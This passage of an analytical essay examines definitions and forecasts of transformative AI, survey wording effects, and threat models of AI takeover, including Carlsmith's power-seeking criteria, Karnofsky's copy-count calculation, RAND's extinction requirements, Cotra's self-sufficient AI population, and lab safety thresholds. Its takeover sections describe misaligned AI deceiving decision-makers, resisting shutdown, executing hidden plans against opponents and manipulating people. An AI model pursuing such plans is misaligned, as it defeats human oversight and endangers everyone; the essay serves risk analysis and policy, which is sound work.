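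The assumed growth rate of effective compute can move a forecast by about a decade. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, covering that distance takes 12 ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(*g*) years, which is about 22 years for *g* = 3.6 and about 12 years for *g* = 10.7. Counting from 2020, those rates give dates of about 2042 and 2032. Cotra's median was later partly because she expected growth to slow as budgets and algorithms approached their limits. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the model's median for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

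Nobody knows how much computing a transformative model needs, so this isn't proof. But at the faster growth rate, even a large error in the estimated requirement would change the date only modestly. If the true requirement were a thousand times higher, growth at that rate would cover the difference in about three years.

The question is still open if the forecast concerns development, meaning the existence of a system that would accelerate growth tenfold if firms used it wherever profitable. Nobody has shown that any present system could do this, but ordinary growth statistics can't rule it out. The commenter's distinction between AGI and transformative AI matters most on this reading, because AI might match people at most mental work and still fall short of Cotra's standard if physical experiments or energy supplies held growth back. Slow adoption can't be what makes it fall short, since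 her definition assumes that firms use the AI wherever it is profitable. To defend 2050, the commenter would need to argue that other obstacles would hold growth down for many years.

Yudkowsky describes the forecast as one of AGI, which makes its date look even later. Alexander also scores it as an AGI forecast and judges it about twenty years too late, since the current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But he is comparing an old forecast with newer ones, because in his view nobody had built AGI when he wrote.

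Marius Hobbhahn's forecasts show that a person can have a fairly definite view of when one milestone will arrive and hardly any view of when another will. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he adapted Cotra's model and got a median of 2036 for when enough computing power would be available to train transformative AI, but cautioned that this wasn't a prediction of widespread use. In a later update, he gave 2030 or earlier as his median for AGI but called himself "mostly confused about TAI" because he held conflicting beliefs about how powerful AI would affect the economy.

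The commenter's defence also leaves Yudkowsky's concern about funding mostly unanswered. If a system could be dangerous soon after someone builds it, a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe needs to know when it will be built, even if growth doesn't accelerate until decades later.

### Two survey questions about feasibility

A forecaster might try to avoid these problems by asking only what AI could do and telling respondents to ignore adoption. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this in its surveys of AI researchers. Its 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, included two similar questions about when machines would outperform people at everything (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

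The first concerned high-level machine intelligence, which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second concerned full automation of labour, which is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable". According to the survey, this point comes once "machines could be built" that would do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions included instructions to ignore aspects of work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

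Each respondent gave three probabilities, each paired with a year. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, but not until 2116 for full automation of labour.

AI Impacts has since published another round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the survey came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Both forecast dates had moved closer, to 2042 and 2098.

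| Year of answers | High-level machine intelligence, 50 percent | Full automation of labour, 50 percent | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The order of the dates is stranger than the size of the gap. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the combined forecasts put it more than half a century later in every round. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and don't know what explains it. Portfolio reports that the latest round left the reason unclear, although differences in the definitions and in how the questions were asked might explain part of it.

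The survey questions differed in framing as well as in the words "task" and "occupation". Only the question about high-level machine intelligence included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before answering about full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may have made full automation seem further away.

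Even the format of a question can shift forecasts by more than a decade. In 2023, two groups of respondents received the same definition of high-level machine intelligence. One group gave the year by which it would reach a stated probability, and their combined forecast reached 50 percent after 17 years. The other gave the probability for stated years, and their combined forecast reached 50 percent after 34 years.

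Some respondents may also have thought about adoption despite the instruction. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire defined full automation by what machines "could be built" to do, then asked how likely it was that this "will happen" within 10, 20 or 50 years. Strictly, this asks when full automation will become possible, but a hurried respondent could easily take it to mean that employers will actually replace everyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar mistake when it describes the full-automation estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", even though the survey told respondents to consider only capability.

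Respondents did not necessarily make the same misreading, since framing alone might have produced the gap. AI Impacts could test the explanations by asking randomly assigned groups the full-automation question with different assumptions about adoption. One group could be told to assume that every employer is willing to switch to machines at once, and another that adoption proceeds at its usual pace. If the first group gave much earlier dates than people who saw the present wording, the latter were probably taking adoption into account. Asking the same people about both milestones would also show whether individuals contradict themselves or the contradiction appears only between groups.

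The word "could" doesn't settle what people are forecasting, because it leaves open who would build the machines, how much they could spend and how long they would have. The same survey was more precise about 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry. It called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to", and told respondents to ignore whether the laboratory would choose to. This definition specifies the builder, the resources and the time allowed. The broader questions leave these details out and add a comparison with the cost of human workers, which depends on wages as well as technology.

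Quoting only one of the two dates can make AI researchers seem far more or far less confident about rapid progress. A reanalysis of the 2023 data, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that reports had quoted the high-level machine intelligence results much more often. It combined the answers about tasks and occupations into one estimate, partly to prevent selective quotation. Combining them makes sense if both groups were forecasting the same event and the wording merely shifted their answers in different directions, but if one group was forecasting an ability and the other its adoption, the combined date describes neither.

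### What a question must state

To score a forecast, people need to know which system it concerns, the deadline, the deployment condition and the measure that decides the outcome. Cotra's forecast could become three questions, each with a deadline of the end of 2036. The cost and computing thresholds in this table are invented.

| Forecast of | System | Deployment condition | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
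| Affordability | A model that would take 10<sup>34</sup> operations to train with 2020 methods | None, because nobody has to train or use it | An equally capable model would cost less than $100 billion to train |
| Development | Any single system, whether or not its developer has released it | Use wherever profitable, at 2036 prices and under 2036 law | An agreed economic model, using results from work trials, predicts growth of at least 20 percent a year |
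| Impact | All AI in use | Whatever use actually occurs | World output grows by at least 20 percent in one year |

The development question is the hardest to score because it asks what would happen in circumstances that may never occur. A forecaster could make the forecast conditional, so that it is scored only if firms use the AI wherever it is profitable. But then a forecast about a system that its developer keeps unused on a server would never be scored, just as Carnap's rule couldn't classify sugar that nobody puts in water. Forecasters could instead agree on a substitute measure, such as an economic model that uses the results of work trials. They could then score the forecast whether or not firms adopt the system, but the score would be only as reliable as the economic model.

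Expert judgment can serve as the measure when no statistic is suitable, provided that anyone reporting the forecast keeps the question's wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which describes a regular survey of AI experts and forecasters, originally presented one result as the probability that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. After readers objected, the institute restored the question's wording. The average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched the "rapid" scenario. A panelist could expect that result and still be almost certain that most of the panel would choose a slower scenario.

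A question also has to specify who will judge the outcome and what evidence they may see. If the directors in the example finish their system in 2035 and tell nobody, a public panel would record that no such system existed at the end of 2036. A forecaster who had predicted its development would then lose points for a correct forecast, unless the question covered only systems that the panel could examine.

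## What a misaligned system must be able to do

A government with a well-worded forecast might know when to expect AI that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, but not whether that AI could take control away from people. To find out, it would need a threat model and the prerequisites for each of its steps.

Some prerequisites are more useful than others. Suppose a bank wants to know when its vault is at risk of burglary. "Money is missing from the vault" is useless because it becomes true only after the burglary. "Someone is tempted to rob the bank" may be true beforehand, but the bank can't check it. "The city has a railway station" is easy to check, but burglars could drive instead. "Someone outside the bank knows the combination" is much better because it is true before the burglary, the bank can look for evidence of a leak, and a plan to open the door quietly depends on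 it. Changing the combination would stop that plan, though a burglar could still drill into the vault.

A prerequisite for an AI catastrophe is likewise useful only if it holds before the harm, people can check it, and the harmful plan depends on it. A prerequisite for one plan may not be a prerequisite for another, as the example of the burglar with the drill shows.

### When the transformation comes too late

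On the realized reading, AI is transformative only once the large change takes place. Transformative AI could then be a prerequisite for catastrophe only if the change always came first. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (Center on Long-Term Risk), Daniel Kokotajlo gives reasons to doubt that it would. He focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That might happen when a developer deploys a misaligned system, or even when the system finishes training, well before anyone sees a disaster.

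Different advances in AI could cause faster growth and loss of control, and one effect could take years longer than the other to follow from the advance that causes it. Before AI can accelerate the world economy, firms have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established rivals. Kokotajlo thinks a political or military takeover might take less time. Cost could also matter, because AI that replaces workers has to be cheaper than they are, whereas a single very capable system might give a political faction its power even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. At $365 million a year, almost no employer would use it to replace a worker, but a government or a large company could afford it.

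If its developers' safety method was defective, a misaligned system might at first only need to convince decision-makers that the method had worked, rather than seize anything. Many respected people would probably be saying already that it had worked. Kokotajlo thinks convincing decision-makers is plausibly much easier than accelerating the world economy.

He also cites a historical precedent in which European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. He admits that the comparison is loose, since human empires with soldiers and ships did the conquering, and accepts that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates.

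But he doesn't have to show which order is more likely. A prerequisite has to hold in every case that the threat model covers, so one credible route to a takeover before growth accelerates is enough to rule out transformation as a prerequisite for takeover in general. Transformation might still be a prerequisite in a narrower threat model, such as one where people gradually hand most businesses and government offices over to AI systems and discover only later that they can't take them back. A regulator worried about that outcome would have good reason to track how much of the economy AI runs.

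Counting the takeover itself as the transformation does not rescue the realized reading, because the takeover cannot be its own prerequisite. AI that disempowered everyone would certainly have precipitated a transition as large as the industrial revolution. Carlsmith agrees in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, but he points out that this transformation is "the result, not the cause". The locked-in reading dates the transformation earlier, to when the takeover becomes all but certain, but the point of no return has arrived by then.

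### Willing users and resisting opponents

The potential reading avoids this delay because a system can qualify on the day its developer finishes it. But its deployment condition differs from the conditions a misaligned system would face in a takeover. Cotra's 2020 definition assumes that firms use the AI wherever it is profitable, so the people around the system want it to work. They give it data, connect it to machinery, notice its mistakes and ask it to try again. A takeover has to succeed against people who cut off the system's access, investigate what it is doing and try to shut it down.

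Carlsmith thinks this kind of conflict sets power-seeking AI apart from other dangerous technologies. A power-seeking system and the people trying to stop it would each be working to defeat the other's plans, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid the clean-up.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much opposition can matter. Suppose a design project has 20 stages, and an AI gets each stage right 95 percent of the time. An engineer checks every stage and has the AI redo its mistakes, so the project ends with a good design after redoing about one stage on average. Now suppose the same AI attempts a hidden plan with 20 steps, and people shut it down after any mistake. If the steps are independent, its chance of success is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 percent. If skilled opponents reduce its chance at each step to 80 percent, its chance of completing the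 plan falls to about 1 percent.

Yet a takeover is easier than commercial success in some respects. Few customers would buy software that works once in 50 attempts, but a misaligned system that could keep trying without anyone noticing might need to succeed only once. It also wouldn't have to cost less than human workers or wait for a licence. The two deployment conditions therefore require different abilities, and a system might be able to transform the economy with its users' help but not take over against opposition, or the reverse.

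Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition seems closer to a loss of control, because it concerns practically irreversible change. But people keep electricity, one of their examples, because they depend on it, not because they are forced to. A technology that could cause irreversible change with people's cooperation may be unable to cause it against their will.

### Three hypothetical systems

Suppose one company sells a set of research services. Each service does one part of scientific work, such as reading the literature, designing experiments or analysing data, far better than people can. If firms used the services wherever it was profitable, the world economy would grow ten times faster. But each service stops once it has answered a request. None pursues an aim of its own, and even together they can't plan for what an opponent might do.

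A second company has an agent, the infiltrator, that is better than any human at breaking into computer systems and persuading people. It can plan how to use these skills against opponents, but it is mediocre at everything else. Firms would pay to use it for security testing and sales, but economic growth would rise only slightly even if they used it wherever that was profitable.

A third company has an autonomous scientist. It can automate research, as Karnofsky's PASTA would, and it also makes long-term plans that account for people's attempts to stop it.

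| System | Would growth rise tenfold if firms used it wherever profitable? | Can it plan against opponents? | Could it take control from people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research services | Yes | No | Not by themselves |
| Infiltrator | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| Autonomous scientist | Yes | Yes | Plausibly, depending on its access and resources |

The potential to transform the economy isn't sufficient for a takeover, as the research services show. A person could still use these services to do harm or to build a more dangerous system, but the plan would come from that person or the later system.

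Carlsmith gives some reasons to think such services could exist in so pure a form, and others to think they may never do so. Tasks such as translating languages and classifying proteins didn't seem to require planning or an understanding of power, at least at the level AI had reached when he wrote, and perhaps most tasks in an automated economy would be similar. Specialised systems might also have less need to plan, and developers might avoid building planners because of the risk. But he thinks planning could be useful enough for developers to want it, and could emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. He also warns that a collection of specialised systems might plan together even if none of them plans alone.

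The infiltrator raises the question of whether the potential to transform the economy is necessary. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on research directions for preventing human extinction from AI, supports the view that narrow abilities could be enough. It lists "social acumen", the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, among the abilities that might make AI unstoppable. Its historical example is the Holocaust, which one man's words did much to bring about. It also compares AI that copies itself very quickly with a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent host because it only has to overcome the immune system.

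Neither comparison is conclusive. Hitler had a party, an army and a state full of people who carried out his orders, and he rose during political turmoil that he hadn't created alone. An infiltrator would also need people to run the power stations and factories, and they might stop cooperating once they understood what was happening. But nobody has shown that an infiltrator would need to be good at science or manufacturing, or able to make the economy grow ten times faster, before it could take control of the people who work in those fields.

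The autonomous scientist and the research services have the same effect on growth, but the scientist is more dangerous because it can plan against opponents. Cotra's growth standard doesn't include this ability. Most discussions of AI takeover are about something like the autonomous scientist, which may be why transformative potential and danger seem to go together.

### A condition that is true by definition

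A defender of the potential reading can reply that the infiltrator might be transformative. If it could seize control of the world, it could cause a transition at least as large as the industrial revolution, however little it would add to growth in ordinary use. Accepting this reply means widening the deployment condition to include a system that acts for itself while people resist, and every system that could take over would then count as transformative.

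The condition is now true but uninformative, because an evaluator must find out whether the infiltrator could take over before they can tell whether it is transformative in this wider sense. If we keep Cotra's growth standard instead, the claim that a system must be transformative to take over becomes informative, but the infiltrator may be a counterexample.

The same difficulty affects the order of events in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which defines "prepotent AI" by two conditions. Deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. Prepotent AI is thus transformative AI that people cannot stop, so transformative AI must be deployed before prepotent AI or at the same time.

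The definitions don't guarantee any time between a system's deployment and the point when people can no longer stop it. If a system becomes unstoppable only after years of use, people may have those years to respond. But if a developer deploys a system that is already unstoppable, an official who was waiting for deployment gets no warning. The report is more helpful where it names abilities that might be enough to make a system unstoppable, such as social acumen, rapid self-replication and the ability to outdo the world's top scientists and engineers in independent research.

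### Abilities that grant power

Carlsmith begins with the threat and works back to the system. His argument concerns AI with three properties, which he defines separately:

- Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world" when performed at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
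- Agentic planning means that the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people and the physical world.

AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. A system with strategic awareness could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. It would also have to use this knowledge when it plans.

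The research services have advanced capability, because they outperform people at science, but they lack the other two properties. The infiltrator could have all three without affecting growth much. Carlsmith states that disempowering humanity doesn't require any particular rate of economic growth.

His conditions work fairly well as prerequisites. A system can meet them before it does any harm, and a plan to keep power depends on them, since a system that doesn't understand the consequences of being switched off has no reason to resist a shutdown. Testers can compare a system with the best human hackers in a controlled setting, but strategic awareness is harder to check. They can ask the system what would follow from a shutdown, but a good answer doesn't show that the system would use that knowledge to pursue an objective.

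Carlsmith's list of tasks makes the phrase "grant significant power" more useful than the circular "able to take over", because an evaluator can measure how well a system persuades people without first deciding whether it could control a country. The phrase is still imprecise, as he acknowledges, and its meaning changes with the circumstances. For example, exceptional hacking skill would grant less power if every defender had equally skilled AI.

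Carlsmith deliberately drew the boundary widely enough to include systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. He was aiming for necessary rather than sufficient conditions for the danger, and said he had yet to hear of a good capability threshold that was both. His preferred precise threshold was the point at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he thought the threat could arise before AI reached it.

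### Numbers as well as skills

Besides being able to do each task, a misaligned system may need the resources to do it on a large scale. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, Karnofsky argued that AI with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough copies of it, meaning that it could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence that invents overwhelming technology, and Karnofsky saw this as an additional danger.

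The calculation compares the computing needed to train a system with the computing needed to run it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that each copy uses 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computing power that trained the system could then run copies for a total of

10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years.

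That is enough for about 300 million copies to run for a year each, equivalent to roughly 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could do research on using computers more efficiently.

The result depends heavily on how much computing each copy is assumed to need. If each copy needed 100 times as much to run and the computing used for training stayed the same, the first population would be about 3 million, which is closer to the workforce of a very large company than to a rival civilisation. Karnofsky expects larger populations if the system arrives later than 2036, the date he assumes, because training would then use more computing.

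In the example, he supposes that someone develops transformative AI, and adds that it can do more or less any intellectual task a remote worker could do. The rest of the argument depends only on that ability and the number of copies, so deleting the word "transformative" would not change the calculation or its conclusion. He expects companies to use AI throughout the economy, which would give it more opportunities, but he says this isn't strictly necessary. If people ran very few copies, a single system that escaped its developer's control might find plenty of computing power and little competition for it.

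People could check in advance whether a system can do most remote work and how many copies the available computers could run, but other parts of Karnofsky's account are harder to check. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies share the goal of overthrowing humanity and coordinate to achieve it. They would also have to prevent people from shutting down their computers, which he thinks a large population of copies could probably do. Their number would be much less alarming if they worked against one another or reported one another's plans.

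### What extinction would require

A team at the RAND Corporation investigated whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They came to think that it would be immensely difficult, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction.

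Vermeer's team identified four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction and concluded that the attempt would fail if any was missing. The AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective and gain control of the physical systems that create the threat. It would also have to conceal its actions for long enough to succeed and persuade people to help. Finally, it would have to keep operating without human support, because it would still have to kill the survivors after society had begun to collapse.

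These requirements are much more specific than "transformative", but only some of them concern what the system can do. The aim of causing extinction is a goal rather than an ability, and control of physical systems depends on access, which Narayanan and Kapoor (AI Snake Oil) would call power rather than capability. Whether a system could keep operating without people depends on what machinery exists as well as on the system's skill.

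People could also lose control before a system meets all the requirements. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, points out that AI would not need to hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it. A system could take control while it still relied on human labour, and replace that labour over the following decades. So even if every item on Vermeer's list is necessary for extinction, a government can't use the list to work out how long it has left to prevent a takeover.

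### A self-sufficient AI population

The last of Vermeer's requirements, carrying on without people, is close to a milestone that Cotra (2026) proposed in *Self-sufficient AI* in response to claims that AGI had already arrived. She disagreed with those claims, but thought the term had become too vague for the argument to be very interesting, and wanted a milestone that people would find more concrete and harder to dispute.

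Cotra's milestone is a completely self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems and supporting physical infrastructure that, if every human suddenly died, could keep making more copies until it reached hard physical limits. The infrastructure includes the chips that run the AI, the industries that make and power the chips, and the robots that build and maintain everything else.

Cotra says the systems would have to repair and replace power plants, buildings and computers just to stay running. They might at first produce more copies by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would have to mine raw materials, make new chips and build more power plants. As some materials ran short or the environment changed, they would need new science and technology. She says a self-sufficient population would probably also train much more capable successors, but she leaves this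 out of the definition because she wants a minimal threshold.

The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose AI could operate robots well enough to build and maintain power stations, but people still did that work. If everyone died, the AI might not be able to produce the robots it needed before the electricity failed. Unless it found some ingenious solution, the AI population wouldn't be self-sufficient, despite having the necessary skills.

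Cotra calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug" of her forecasting target. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can handle every part of its own production, because that would make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a much longer delay has an important disagreement with her about the future, and a milestone that depends on deployment makes that disagreement visible.

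The milestone also has an advantage as a prerequisite, because the plan requires infrastructure that already exists. A misaligned system that could run robots but had none would have the potential for self-sufficiency, but it couldn't keep its computers on after killing the people who maintained their power supply. The AI population must already be able to survive without people, but no change in human living standards or economic output as large as an industrial revolution has to happen first.

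Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. On the ten-year estimate, if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, AI could probably continue to live, grow and evolve for centuries.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects the milestone much later. In his conversation with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never happening, with a median of 50 years. He thinks robots need much better hands and must become far cheaper to repair. He also doubts that AI would know enough about how chip factories work in practice, since much of that knowledge is held by experienced workers and isn't in textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have strong reasons to train AI on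 those tasks, and that more intelligent AI could fill gaps by experimenting. They disagree about things people can observe, such as the number of robots in use and the jobs people still do in chip factories.

### Why not ask whether AI could take over?

Cotra is professionally interested in whether AI could take over the world, so she considers a more direct milestone, which is that AI systems could take over if they worked together. She finds this milestone much more confusing, partly because it is unclear what counts as a takeover. For example, if a country's elected leaders stayed in office but approved every decision AI recommended, people might disagree about whether AI had taken over. Her own definition refers to the sudden death of every human, which leaves little room for such disputes, though there could still be a period when nobody knew how replaceable the last few human workers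 were.

AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also bring about its own end, so self-sufficiency is a prerequisite for any plan in which AI kills everyone and continues to exist. It isn't a prerequisite for every possible extinction, because some AI might not need to survive. Kokotajlo mentions the possibility that some AI might want an existential catastrophe, for example because its goal was to minimise something and it thought that systems without that goal might replace it.

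Cotra also concedes that takeover might not require self-sufficiency. AI could plausibly control the world while people continued to do essential physical work, or it could become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into providing what it lacked. She therefore says that nobody should wait for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before putting safety measures in place. The milestone can still suggest what to watch for earlier, because a system that tried to take over soon would be taking steps towards greater independence from people.

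In the conversation with Lee, Cotra calls full self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and suggests asking how many people an AI population still needs. She guesses that it currently needs tens of millions. If it needed only hundreds or thousands, a few people whom AI had coerced or won over might be enough to sustain it. It would also matter whether those people had to be experts or could follow instructions from AI through an earpiece.

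Lee thinks that AI could direct a society of willing human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He doubts that a few thousand workers would be enough, because essential jobs are scattered across the world. If AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the work that robots can't. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole AI supply chain and track the number of people it needs. That number would be a much better guide to one of the takeover plan's main requirements than the economy's growth rate, though it wouldn't establish when a takeover had become possible.

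Cotra later added more stages in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. A sector reaches adequacy when AI can keep it going without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would increase productivity. She applies the stages separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants.

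She expects AI to reach supremacy in AI research first and then to learn the physical skills that production requires. Once AI reached supremacy in production, a stage well past bare self-sufficiency, she thinks it would be "trivial" for it to take over the world if it wanted to. By then, in her view, every country would depend entirely on an automated military. That dependence would result from deployment, and governments could decide to avoid it even if AI had the skills to run their armed forces.

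### Keeping the term for the stakes

"Transformative AI" can still be a useful term in work on catastrophic risk, even if it is a poor prerequisite. A minister who hears only that a system is excellent at hacking may think of stolen credit cards. Comparing the possible consequences with the industrial revolution shows why the minister should treat the risk as more than ordinary crime, and why a funder might spend a large part of its budget on it. Karnofsky originally used the term for this reason in 2016, when he was choosing which causes deserved attention rather than deciding whether a particular system was safe.

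The term may also help people decide when to prepare. AI that can automate research could help its users build more dangerous systems, including ones that plan. The research services in the example couldn't take over alone, but a company might use them to develop the autonomous scientist within a few years. The same services might help people find ways to control it. Carlsmith expects many AI systems that lack his three properties to exist alongside those that have them, and thinks the systems that lack them may help manage the risk.

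Forecasts of transformative AI can therefore be indirect evidence about when dangerous systems will arrive. Carlsmith used them this way in 2021. He estimated a chance of about 65 percent that people could build and afford systems with all three of his properties before 2070. One of the data points he listed was Cotra's model, which put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at more than 65 percent. The two estimates are similar but concern different systems, so treating them as one forecast assumes that both kinds of system will arrive together.

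How well the term marks the period for preparation depends on whether that assumption is true. If the abilities needed for research, hacking, persuasion and planning develop at about the same time, the date of transformative AI is a reasonable guide to when the danger begins. If they develop years apart, the infiltrator might arrive while the economy is growing at 3 percent a year and AI that could speed up that growth tenfold is still far off.

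## Safety thresholds and contracts worded as "has" or "can"

Some AI companies publish safety frameworks, which name thresholds and describe the precautions a company plans to take when its AI reaches them. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's reason is that faster AI research could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. The use of "has" or "can" in a threshold's wording affects when the precautions begin.

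Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses both "has" and "can". A model reaches the "acceleration" level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result. It reaches the "automation" level if it "can fully automate" what any Google research team working on better AI does, at roughly comparable cost. If the system that the directors kept on an isolated server could do such research, it would reach the automation level without reaching the acceleration level.

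Google describes its critical levels as the minimal capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm. The acceleration level doesn't fit that description because it is defined by how a model has been used and what resulted, rather than by an ability. Two identical models could fall on different sides of it if researchers had used only one of them.

Two of Google's remarks help explain the wording. Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' workflows, not from a model alone, so testing only the model could miss it. Google also says that for most dangers, testers must allow for outsiders who try harder than the company to draw out a model's abilities. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may treat its own research progress as evidence.

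That evidence arrives late, so Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels. These thresholds can draw on test results and expert assessments, and are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google can therefore start preparing based on a judgment about a model's abilities, before anyone has recorded an acceleration.

### Frameworks that accept either kind of evidence

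Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models "would be able to fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, for reasons that probably include automated research. Either a realized change or a forecast can therefore meet the second condition.

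OpenAI tracks self-improvement in its *Preparedness Framework* because it could create new challenges for human control of AI. The 2025 edition sets two alternative criteria for Critical, the higher of its two levels. The "leading indicator" is an AI research agent with superhuman ability. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post criticising the threshold, summarises the "lagging indicator" as a fivefold acceleration between model generations, sustained for several months. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

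| Company | Threshold | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Acceleration level | Use of the model has sped up AI progress |
| Google | Automation level | The model can do a research team's work |
| Anthropic | Full substitution | The models could replace all its researchers |
| Anthropic | Doubled progress | Progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to |
| OpenAI | Critical, leading indicator | An agent has superhuman research ability |
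| OpenAI | Critical, lagging indicator | Progress has been about five times faster for months |

Google's threshold for stealth and awareness of surroundings is worded differently. A model meets it if its abilities mean that, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. This wording shifts the burden of proof, because not knowing what the model can do is enough to trigger precautions. The classification also depends partly on the quality of the tests, so a better test could put an unchanged model back below the threshold.

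### What counts as doubled progress

Anthropic describes the 2025 version of its acceleration threshold as "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The 2026 rewrite replaced this ability with progress that the company observes or expects.

The new test requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

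Doubled progress means as much progress in one year as the baseline would give in two. Anthropic's example assumes that in a normal year compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies effective scale by 3 × 3 = 9. Two years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year of doubled progress must multiply effective scale by about 81, not 18.

Anthropic clarified the test in April 2026 because readers could have taken an earlier version to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The two meanings differ substantially. Suppose AI makes researchers productive enough that algorithms improve at twice their usual pace, ninefold in a year instead of threefold, while computing still grows threefold. Effective scale then rises 27-fold, which is one and a half years of normal progress. Two years of normal progress is an 81-fold rise. To reach that with the same growth in computing, algorithms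 would have to improve 27-fold in the year, three times their usual pace.

Anthropic measures progress partly with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. An analyst looks for a date when the trend became steeper and compares the slopes before and after it. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, the new slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the old one, depending on the date chosen, according to *Overview*, an online summary of that model's system card. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests.)

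That range includes values above and below 2, so whether progress had doubled could depend on the date chosen. The measured slope didn't settle whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic judged that it hadn't, because it attributed the faster progress to advances by human researchers, but it was less confident in this judgment than it had been for any earlier model.

### Anthropic's changing answer in 2026

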